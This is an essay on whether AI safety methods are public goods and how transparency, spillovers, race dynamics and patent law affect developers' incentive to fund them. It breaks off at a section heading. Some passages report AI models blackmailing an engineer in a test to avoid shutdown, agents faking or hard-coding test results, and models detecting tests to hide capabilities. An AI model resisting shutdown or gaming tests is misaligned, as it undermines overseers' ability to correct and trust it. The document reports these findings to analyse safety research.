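# Safety Methods as Public Goods: How Research Transparency Affects AI Developers' Incentive to Do Safety Work

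## What public goods are and why safety methods resemble them

A safety method is any technique, test, tool or finding that helps a developer (a company that trains advanced AI models) make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Finding one can take a research team months and a lot of computing power, but using one that somebody else has described usually takes much less. Economists study goods with this pattern as public goods, and their standard prediction is that private companies, left alone, will produce too few of them. This prediction is relevant to a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) listed more transparency from AI companies among the plan's main demands. If everyone could see every developer's research, it is unclear who would keep paying for safety research.

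A case from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much work it can take to find a safety method. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a remedy. The researchers first tried the obvious one, training the model on examples of an assistant resisting the same sort of temptation. About 10,000 examples reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent. The best training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, and 3 million tokens (the word fragments that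 models read) of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. When the researchers skipped the last step in producing the data, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose back to 19 percent.

A rival developer that reads this and applies it can skip the failed attempts, and knows what kind of data to make and where to spend its effort. It still has to write its own principles, generate its own conversations, and train and test its own model. Other methods take almost no work to copy. In October 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme published a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model picks up less of it as a habit. For instance, the developer might tell the model to hard-code the answer that will pass a software test. A rival can copy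 this technique by editing a few lines of text.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is non-rival if one party's use of it leaves no less for others. It is non-excludable if nobody can practicably keep others from using it. Paul Samuelson brought the first criterion into modern economics in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959. A public good meets both. The two criteria together produce four kinds of good, with these examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*:

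| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: food | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Non-excludable** | Common-pool good: fish stocks | Public good: national defence |

The word "public" is slightly misleading, because the definition doesn't depend on whether a government pays for the good. Goods can also change category. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to any radio broadcast, until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and partly because the state prosecutes thieves. Patents and secrecy make research excludable in a similar way. The encyclopedia gives the example of the steam engine, where the idea is a public good even though each engine is a private one.

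Free riding means using what others paid for while contributing less oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people. Two developers deciding whether to fund a safety method could face the same payoffs. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each developer therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does (100 beats 25, and 0 beats −50), so the method never gets made, even though both would have gained by splitting the cost.

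The result depends on the cost, though. If the method costs 80 instead, a developer that expects no help still gains 20 by paying for it alone. The method gets made, the rival uses it for free, and the developers disagree only about who should pay. A safety method can therefore be a public good and still get funded. But a self-interested developer compares the cost with its own benefit and ignores everyone else's, so it will pass over methods that cost more than they are worth to it, including some that would be well worth the money to the industry as a whole. How often this happens depends largely on whether real safety methods are more like the 150 case or the 80 case.

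The 100 that the rival gets for free is a spillover, the part of one developer's research results that rivals can use without paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for advanced AI, applies this idea to safety research. Economists consistently find more spillovers from intangible assets such as algorithms than from other kinds, and safety research is mostly intangible, with upfront costs. The study concludes that developers probably undersupply exploratory safety work. This is an inference from general findings about research, not a measurement of AI developers.

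### Three things people call "AI safety"

Whether AI safety is a public good depends on whether the term means knowledge of how to make a system safe, the safety of one developer's product, or the world's freedom from catastrophe.

Knowledge is always non-rival. If ten developers train their models on advice conversations, an eleventh can still use the same idea. Excluding people from knowledge is possible, but only for a while. IPPT's *Public goods*, a reference page on intellectual property, observes that everyone can use an intangible thing once its holder has communicated it to others, and Thomas Jefferson made much the same point in a letter of 1813. Anthropic could keep its recipe from every other company before publishing it, but could not take it back afterwards. In the terms of the table, a secret safety method is a club good with one member, and disclosure turns it into a public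 good. Secrecy can also fail without any leak. *Inoculation prompting* reports that more than one group was studying the technique at the same time, and that they found out about each other late in the work. If one group had kept its work secret, another would still have had the method.

The safety of a product is more like an ordinary feature. Only Claude's users benefit from its honest answers, so the developer can charge for honesty. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally drives these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may spend too little, because the firms do not fully pay it for the value its safety work creates. This shortfall results from how the provider and the firms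 divide the money, and it would exist even if no rival copied anything. Buyers also have little reason to pay to prevent external harm, meaning harm to people other than a product's maker and buyer.

Freedom from catastrophe is non-rival and non-excludable even without disclosure. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing developers and assumes that a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to gain. With three developers in the model, each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge that protects every later system. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a year of this research cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

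Distinguishing between the three changes some conclusions. A developer that discovers a safety method and uses it in secret still makes the world somewhat safer. A published method is a public good in the textbook sense even if nobody applies it, but it protects people only when someone does.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may underprovide AI safety because its benefits are public while its costs fall on individual companies. They note that computing power, research funding and specialised talent are all rival and excludable, even when the knowledge they produce is neither. They also distinguish goods that need one breakthrough from goods that are only as secure as the weakest participant. A new technique for making models robust is the first kind, since one discovery can serve everybody, and basic safety wherever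 anyone builds AI is the second. Wulfsohn (2016) had drawn a similar line in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, using the economist Scott Barrett's classification. Wulfsohn put the technical problem of safe AI alongside asteroid defence, where one capable party may find it worthwhile to pay for everyone, and put avoiding a race alongside nuclear non-proliferation, where many parties have to hold back at once.

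Blomquist and colleagues are less convincing on excludability. They argue that AI safety is non-excludable mainly because AI and its risks are global. That argument holds for freedom from catastrophe, but not for an advance in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), which is one of their examples, because its discoverer can decline to publish it. They grant that intellectual property may restrict such knowledge "temporarily", but in a field that moves this fast, a temporary restriction could be worth a lot. A few months of lead time, the period in which an inventor uses a method before rivals do, might cover much of the method's commercial life.

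### Which safety work a developer can keep to itself

Monitoring is probably the easiest to withhold. It includes classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag dangerous requests or answers, and systems that detect suspicious patterns among users. Both can run on the developer's own computers, where outsiders see little more than the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a report on the kinds of safeguards its members use or study and their known limitations. A developer can share information at that level and still withhold the details that would let a rival rebuild its system. It has a legitimate reason to withhold them, because they could also help an attacker.

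Rivals can rarely tell from a finished model how it was trained, so a developer can usually choose when they learn about its training methods. Once it publishes a method, a competent rival needs little else to use it. Researchers have chosen to publish several recent methods. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) released a paper, *Model Spec Midtraining*, and code for training models on documents about their intended values before the usual safety training. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI shared an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts.

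Evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, are also private until their owner shares them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal evaluations on the other's models and published the results. A rival's use of a test does not make it less useful, but publication can, because later models may be trained on text that describes it. A developer may therefore keep a test private for reasons unrelated to competition. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so that the models could not have known of it. Commercial considerations have sometimes favoured openness. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that companies were often willing to share work on evaluations because it revealed little about how to improve performance.

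Interpretability tools are harder to keep from outsiders because outsiders can build them too. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that academics do not need the largest models to improve these tools. They also see relatively few problems with publishing this work, whereas some research on resisting attacks is safer unpublished. Of the 80 safety papers they collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, 19 concerned interpretability. Those counts are now old and omit research the companies did not publish, which matters most here.

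A developer may be the only party that knows about an internal failure, but once it reports the failure, others can learn the lesson from a single sentence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses one such case. Anthropic had reported that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of a model's chains of thought, its written-out reasoning, to the signal that rewarded it during training. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. Every rival could easily check its own systems for the same mistake, while Anthropic received a critical article. The main deterrent to this kind of disclosure is embarrassment, which the economics of copying does little to explain.

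### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about transparency is as follows. Each step could be false, or true of only some safety methods, and the sections below test them one by one.

1. Copying is cheap. A safety method costs a lot to discover and little to apply once somebody has described it.
2. The developer that pays captures only part of the value. The rest spills over to rivals or goes to the public, so the developer will pass over some research that would be worth its cost to everyone together.
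3. Patents do not close the gap. They give a developer too little control over rivals' use of a safety method to restore the missing return.
4. Secrecy closes some of it. A developer that keeps a method to itself gains lead time, and with it a reason to pay.
5. Full transparency removes secrecy. If nearly all frontier research is public at once, the protection in step 4 goes, and some of the willingness to pay for safety research goes with it.

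In the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project argues that sharing all algorithms removes a developer's advantage over its competitors, and with it the incentive to race for better algorithms. It counts this as a benefit because it has in mind research that makes AI more capable. The same reasoning should apply to a costly safety method, unless developers have reasons to pay for safety that remain even when competitors can copy their work. The plan's listed drawbacks include the possibility that companies will avoid safety research that makes them look bad, but not the possibility that they will avoid it because competitors get the results for free. Blomquist and colleagues had raised that concern in general terms a year earlier, warning that companies might invest less if others expected them to share their advances while bearing the cost alone.

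Step 1 may also be getting weaker. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found ways to reduce deception and nine other failures in AI models. Their best methods beat ideas from experienced human researchers, and the best one against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. If agents make discovery cheap too, more safety methods will resemble the radio station that costs 80, which one party will pay for even while the other listens for free. However, the agents worked on failures that already had benchmarks. Noticing a new kind of failure and working out how to measure it may stay expensive for longer.

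## Why a developer that pays for safety research captures only part of its value

Suppose a safety method costs 10 to discover and is worth 4 to each of five developers, or 20 in total. A developer that funded it alone would pay 10 to gain 4, so none would do so. If all five split the cost, each would pay 2 and come out 2 ahead. But three developers could also fund it themselves for about 3.3 each, and the other two would gain 4 without paying, so every developer would rather be one of those two.

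Paul Samuelson gave the general test for how much of a public good is worth paying for in 1954, in a paper of only two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. A developer can usually run a few more experiments or a few fewer, so it has to decide when to stop. Samuelson's condition is to go on until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

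MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each MB is what one party would pay for a little more of the good, and MC is the cost of providing it. The MBs are added together because the good is non-rival, so a finding that five developers can all use is worth the total that the five would pay for it. A developer that considers only its own profit stops when its own MB has fallen to MC, while the sum of the MBs is still above MC.

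*Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains the condition with two flatmates choosing how large a flat to rent. If together they would give up more for another square foot than it costs, both can gain from a larger flat; if they would give up less, both can gain from a smaller one. In another example from the notes, two people each get a benefit equal to the square root of the amount of a public good, which costs 1 per unit. The efficient amount is 1 unit, but a person who pays alone and considers only their own benefit buys a quarter of a unit. With five people, the same arithmetic gives an efficient amount of 6.25 units, but a lone buyer still buys only a quarter of a unit. These ratios depend on the square root and are not estimates for AI. In general, though, when more parties benefit, the efficient amount rises and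 the amount any one of them would buy alone stays the same.

Samuelson's condition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a good is worth to each party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have a reason to understate a good's worth if they hope others will pay for it. A developer that expected a bill for its share of an interpretability tool's cost would have the same reason to call the tool nearly useless.

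### Arrow on why markets underfund research

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treated research as the production of information. He concluded that competitive markets would spend too little on it because it is risky, because inventors can capture only part of its value, and because people can reuse information without using it up.

The risk arises because nobody can predict the result of research from what goes into it. Insurance would not help much, since a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. The best solution Arrow saw within private enterprise was a large corporation that runs many projects, each small relative to its revenue, and so in effect insures itself. The leading AI developers fit this description fairly well. When Anthropic's researchers found that 10,000 training examples had barely reduced blackmail,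 they could try something else. Risk is therefore probably the weakest of Arrow's reasons in the case of AI safety, at least for the largest companies.

Arrow's argument about appropriability, meaning how much of an invention's value its inventor can capture, applies much better. In the example above, 16 of the 20 goes to the other four developers. The discoverer could try to recover it by selling them the method, but Arrow gave two reasons why such sales tend to fail. First, any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so undercut the seller. Second, a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has the information for free. Inoculation prompting, the technique of asking a model for bad behaviour during training so that it does not become a habit, is an extreme case because a developer could hardly explain it well enough to convince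 a buyer without giving it away. Arrow added that using information in a product tends to reveal at least part of it, and that employees take it with them when they change jobs.

Once information exists, society benefits most if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on, but at that price its producer earns nothing. To the extent that an inventor captures the value, other people use the invention too little. A developer that keeps a safety method exclusive therefore has more reason to pay for it, but its rivals' users go without the protection.

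Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research, which is useful only as an input to further research. A company often profits from such work only if it can stop others from using it. By this reasoning, developers should be more willing to fund a filter that will block dangerous requests next month than a theory of how models represent their goals. Arrow's argument, which covers research in general, gives a good reason to expect too little safety research, but he did not estimate how large the shortfall is.

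### Spillover and external harm

So far, the example has counted only the method's value to developers. Suppose the method also prevents 15 worth of external harm, which is harm to people who are neither developers nor their customers. Its total value is then 35. The developer that pays for it still gains 4, while rivals gain 16, which is the spillover, and the people protected from external harm gain 15.

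These are separate market failures, and fixing one leaves the other in place, though people often confuse them when they call AI safety a public good. The table compares the original method with a more expensive one that has the same benefits. Each is worth 35, so both are worth funding. The table assumes that each developer's products cause an equal share of the external harm, so a developer that had to pay for its own share would save 3 by using either method.

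| Arrangement | Return to the developer that pays | Does it fund a method costing 10? | Does it fund a method costing 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure cured | 4 | No | No |
| Rivals pay the discoverer what the method is worth to them | 20 | Yes | No |
| Every developer pays for the harm its own products do | 7 | No | No |
| Both | 35 | Yes | Yes |

Charging rivals gets the cheaper method developed, but it doesn't help the members of the public who would have benefited from the expensive one. Making developers pay for harm raises the method's value to the developer that discovers it from 4 to 7, but it raises the value to each rival by the same amount, so the spillover grows from 16 to 28. Developers then want the method more but still hope that another developer will pay for it.

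Cars show the same difference between external harm and spillovers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the recall to illustrate external harm, since a driver whose brakes fail may hit a pedestrian who bought nothing from Volkswagen. If Volkswagen designed a better brake and another carmaker copied it, the copying would be a spillover. The two problems need separate remedies, such as a licence fee for the copied brake and compensation for the injured pedestrian. The paper's AI example of external harm is a biased risk-assessment tool that courts buy and that harms people accused of crimes.

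### What models of an AI race add

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of how competition can lower spending on safety. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. A company that shifts money from safety to speed improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. The companies end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems, and all of them would have preferred that no one had cut safety spending. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

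Being second can also be an advantage, partly because a latecomer can use the leader's research without paying for it. If that advantage is large, developers have less reason to race. These spillovers therefore reduce both the incentive to hurry and the incentive to pay for research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal model of such a race. In the model, each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it does arrive.

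In the model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms still race above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend on both speed and safety, but beyond the critical number it makes AGI riskier.

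Recent models disagree about whether a worse potential catastrophe makes firms more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a worse shared catastrophe does not deter the race, and it widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find nearly the opposite. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's development gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm gains by leaving on its own) is a race. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or hold back, and at high risk the race is no longer an equilibrium.

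The difference comes largely from what the firms stand to win and whether they can respond to each other. *Strategic Preemption* concerns a contest with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning while they wait, and each can observe the other and adjust. They contrast this with the Chicago model, in which firms decide once and for all. Several developers already sell competing AI models, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better, though a company that expects AGI to settle the contest may not share those assumptions.

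Even the optimistic result does not solve the problem of external harm. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so they may keep racing despite a danger that is serious for the public but minor for shareholders. They would hold back more readily if they also cared about the losses to society.

These models say less about spillovers than one might hope. Safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model improves by itself, at a rate neither firm pays for. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, do let developers buy safety, but each developer's safety depends only on its own spending and its own system:

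safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The exponent θ stands for the safety tax, the extra expense or lost performance from using a safety method. If θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. No term in the formula lets one developer benefit from another's discovery. Gan's model comes closer because it includes a common stock of safety knowledge. So the racing models help explain why a developer might neglect safety measures it could already take, but the claim that developers spend too little on discovering new ones still rests mainly on Arrow's reasoning and on economists' findings about research in general.

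Fudenberg and Koh identify another benefit of safety research that a developer cannot charge for. When safety advances faster, firms can sustain restraint under a wider range of conditions. That restraint benefits everyone, including developers that contributed nothing to the research. But a race remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

### The objection that safe products sell

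Buyers don't want AI systems that invent facts or delete their files. If they will pay more for systems that behave well, developers already have a reason to fund safety, and the shortfall in funding could be small. According to Askell and colleagues, this argument requires companies and their customers to have accurate information about how safe a product is, and customers to act on it. A company that sells dangerous products then loses sales and reputation, and may also face lawsuits. In their view, drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety roughly because law, regulation and customers together make failures expensive for the company responsible.

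Tsoy's supply-chain model provides the best support for the objection. Tsoy uses the example of travel agencies that answer customers with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The model provider first decides how much to spend on safety. The agencies then negotiate fees with the provider, decide how much safety training to add, and compete for customers. In the model, more safety training always reduces accidents, but each extra training example helps less than the one before.

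Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than is best for the industry, because part of what an agency gains from having fewer accidents is business it takes from the others. In Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are about halfway between unrelated and identical, a small cut in one firm's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that firm as it is to the industry. More competition does not always make products safer, though, because it also reduces profits, and under some conditions total spending on safety falls.

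The provider is in a weaker position because it pays for its safety work before negotiations begin, and an agency that benefits from the work can then bargain over how much to pay. If the agencies pay by subscription, the provider's share of the joint gain equals its bargaining power, so a provider with half the bargaining power receives half the gain but bears the entire cost of its safety work. The agencies might be willing as a group to pay for more, but they negotiate one by one. Agencies are therefore a third group that can capture some of the value of safety work, alongside rivals and outsiders. Arrow noticed something similar with major inventions, where customers gain from lower prices even if the inventor can charge every producer a royalty.

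Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and the model's main measure of welfare omits harm to consumers from accidents. This leaves reliability and everyday agent errors, where the objection is strongest and largely right. A company that buys a coding agent soon notices if the agent fakes its test results, and it can switch to another. The same is true of a customer-service bot that makes up refund policies or an assistant that emails the wrong person. Jensen and colleagues also allow for such products, suggesting that θ may be close to zero or even negative where buyers reject unsafe systems, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

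A developer's commercial incentive to prevent failures is much weaker when the failures are rare, because buyers seldom see them. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10 million tasks, a customer that runs 10,000 tasks a year has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it that year. A slightly more dangerous rival would look the same to that customer. Testing before release could in principle reveal the difference, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that such tests have become harder to rely on. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

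Buyers may also understand a danger but not mind it because it falls on someone else. Askell and colleagues mention facial recognition, which a purchaser might use to suppress political speech. A company that builds in safeguards pays to protect people who are not its customers. Microsoft responded to this problem by calling for industry-wide regulation.

A developer's size also limits how much it gains from preventing harm, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Take a developer worth $100 billion whose system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would not pay $2 billion for a method that removed the danger, even if the law held it fully responsible and it had no rivals to copy the method.

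Some developers do more than this reasoning predicts. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, mostly without legal obligation. Fear of later regulation and the convictions of employees may each explain part of this. Askell and colleagues expect such convictions to push companies towards more safety, and they treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to study a bad case.

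Commercial demand may also lead developers to fund some protection against catastrophe incidentally. Training that stops a coding agent from cheating on tests makes the agent easier to sell, and it might also make a more capable system less inclined to deceive its developers about something serious. It is uncertain how much the benefit would carry over. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for safety work without this overlap, such as a test whose only purpose is to catch a model hiding dangerous abilities.

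Even when safe products sell well, customers pay for the product and not for the discovery behind it. The opening example valued the method at 4 to each developer whether or not the others had it, but a feature that buyers notice is worth more to a developer that offers it alone. That developer could take customers from its rivals and might earn 12, enough to justify spending the 10. Once all five developers offered the feature, none would win customers with it, and price competition could pass much of the benefit on to buyers. The return on this kind of safety work therefore depends heavily on how long the developer can stop rivals from using the method. If a method only prevents a rare catastrophe, its discoverer could keep it exclusive for years and still earn almost nothing from it, because buyers would not pay for it.

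## Why patents do not secure the return on safety research

A patent is the usual legal remedy for the problem Arrow described. The inventor explains publicly how an invention works, and in return the state lets the inventor stop others from using it, normally for 20 years from the application date. Arrow also pointed out that a buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, and once the buyer has seen it, they have it for free. A patent helps with this because a rival that has read it still needs the owner's permission to use the invention.

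Real patents correct much less than the full spillover. Even a perfect patent would correct only the spillover, because the people whom a safety method protects from external harm don't buy licences.

Anthropic's remedy for blackmail was training on advice conversations whose answers Claude had rewritten to fit the company's principles. If a developer had discovered this method and applied for a US patent before telling anyone, the application would have had to teach others to carry it out without undue experimentation, according to Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026), a guide for people who draft such applications. The patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months, often before it has decided whether to grant them, so the developer could give up its secret without getting a patent.

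### Whether the law allows a patent on a training method

US law allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. The courts have added three exceptions: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Mathematics counts as an abstract idea, which poses a problem for patenting machine learning methods, since training a model consists of calculation.

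The leading case is *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice held patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades to reduce the risk that one side fails to pay. The Supreme Court ruled that using a go-between was an abstract idea and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Martin's *PERA-Phrasing The Judicially Created Patent Eligibility Doctrine* sets out the two-step test that courts have applied since. A judge examines the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what its owner can stop others from doing, and first asks whether they are essentially about one of the three exceptions. If they are, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" that makes them significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. Critics complain that the second step often just repeats the first.

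The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, first applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp.* (2025). Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programmes television stations show. The court held that applying established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data does not qualify for a patent, but it did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

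Five months later the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) took a friendlier line in a case about just such an improvement. The USPTO's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) concerned an application from Google DeepMind for a way to train a model on a second task without ruining its performance on the first. The method estimates how much each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) matters to the first task, and then penalises changes to the important ones. DeepMind researchers had already published a version of it in 2017, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, where training minimises this quantity:

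loss = (loss on the new task) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its value after the first task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A developer could in principle use the same penalty to keep later training from weakening the effects of a model's safety training.

An appeal panel at the patent office had rejected the application as mathematics. A second panel, led by the office's director, John Squires, overturned that rejection because the claims, though they contained a mathematical calculation, as a whole improved how the model operates. Squires added that excluding AI innovations from the patent system would endanger American leadership in the technology. In December 2025, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added the decision to the manual that patent examiners follow, while stating that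 it announced no new practice.

Examiners may be somewhat easier to persuade as a result. The office's appeal board upheld 88.3 percent of eligibility rejections, for inventions of all kinds, in the first three quarters of 2025, and still upheld 75.4 percent in the fourth, after Squires took office (Borella and DeGroft, 2026). In November 2026, lawyers still said that eligibility was hard to establish at the office, as Davis (2026) reported in *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles*.

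The courts decide for themselves whether a patent is valid, and they have not followed the patent office. Legal 500 warns applicants not to treat *Desjardins* as proof that similar claims would survive a lawsuit. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit invalidated a patent on processing everyday language that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and its licensee had asserted against Amazon's Alexa (Crouch, 2026, *The Recentive Ratchet*). The Supreme Court had refused to review *Recentive* two months earlier. On 16 November 2026 it turned away two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). A developer could thus publish its method to get a patent from an office receptive to AI inventions, then lose the patent in court.

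The imagined patent on advice conversations looks especially weak because the training data is most of what is new about the method. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled on two patents covering the analysis of orthodontic images. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* describes the case as an extension of *Recentive*. Some claims required training on more than 1,000 images of patients' teeth. The court held that this was not enough, since training on a particular set of data is part of what machine learning is. The ruling does not bind later panels, but a judge who agreed with it might see little difference between choosing pictures of teeth and choosing conversations about ethics. The developer would do better to emphasise the rewriting step, if it could show that this step changed how training works.

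Inoculation prompting would probably struggle for similar reasons. An interpretability tool that only calculates something about a model could be ineligible under *In re McFadden* (2026), in which the Federal Circuit held that improving generic calculations on a standard computer is still abstract, as Mondaq's *USPTO And Federal Circuit Decisions Reveal Patent Eligibility Parameters For AI Use* explains. Monitoring has better precedents. Kim's memo includes a virus scanner and a system that detects suspicious network activity among its examples of valid improvements, and both resemble tools that watch for misuse of an AI model. But the wording of the claims still matters. In March 2026 the Federal Circuit found Columbia University's claims on detecting malicious software abstract at the first step because they did not require the improvements that Columbia relied on. It sent the case back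 for a lower court to consider the second step.

The easiest methods to copy, such as a recipe for data or a line in a prompt, seem to be among the hardest to patent.

Europe applies a different test. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs only "as such", and a claim that involves a computer usually avoids this exclusion. The European Patent Office then asks whether the invention is a non-obvious solution to a technical problem, considering only the features that help solve it. Its guidelines treat sorting documents by their content as a linguistic purpose rather than a technical one, which could prevent a patent on a filter that checks messages for dangerous requests.

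Congress could change which inventions are eligible for patents in the United States. Mondaq's *Is The 4th Time A Charm?* describes a July 2026 Senate hearing on the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the courts' exceptions to eligibility with a fixed list. The list would exclude a mathematical formula on its own, but not one that forms part of a useful process, so many training methods would probably be eligible. The bill would not remove the other obstacles.

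### What happens after the developer applies

An eligible invention must also be new and non-obvious. DeepMind's application won on eligibility in September 2025 but did not become a patent, because the panel left in place an earlier finding that the method was obvious. DeepMind had filed it in January 2019. A wait that long is unusual, but waits of more than two years are common. By comparison, Anthropic reported the blackmail problem in 2025 and published its remedy in 2026.

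Faster procedures exist, and some countries have offered them specifically for AI. US law also sometimes lets an owner claim royalties for the period between publication and grant, provided that whoever used the invention knew about the application and the final claims are substantially the same as the published ones. These rules only partly make up for the delay, because the owner cannot get a court to stop a rival until the patent is granted. By then the rival may have trained several generations of models and switched to a better method.

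A rival can also design around a patent, because it generally infringes a method claim only if it carries out every step or an equivalent. It would not want to skip the rewriting step in the advice-conversation method, because the method works much less well without that step. But it might replace the conversations with short stories about people who face dilemmas. It might also train on documents about the model's intended values, as Li and colleagues did.

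The developer could try to cover these alternatives with a broader claim, such as one on training a model with examples of ethical reasoning. But a court would be more likely to call that an abstract idea, and an examiner more likely to find that somebody had done it before. Legal 500 instead advises specifying in the claim the mechanism that produces the improvement. This makes the patent easier to defend, but competitors can more easily avoid it by using a different mechanism.

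If a rival copies a patented method exactly, the owner may never find out, because the copying happens inside a private training run. A model that handles ethical dilemmas well could have learned to do so in many ways, so its answers prove little. A US court can order a company to hand over its training records, but the owner first needs plausible grounds for a lawsuit. The owner might get those grounds from a former employee or from a paper the rival has published, though a rival that wanted to hide its copying would avoid publishing one.

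A patent also applies only in the country that grants it, while anyone in the world can read the method it describes. Calvin and Leung (2020) explain in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* that an inventor must apply separately in each country and cannot use a patent from one to sue over copying in another. If the developer holds only a US patent, a company that trains its models in China can use the method freely there and may be able to sell the resulting model to Americans. US law restricts imports of products made abroad by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this rule covers physical goods and not information, and a court might well regard a trained model as information. Few American companies would move a training run overseas just to avoid one patent, so the gap matters more for developers that already train elsewhere.

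### How developers use their patents

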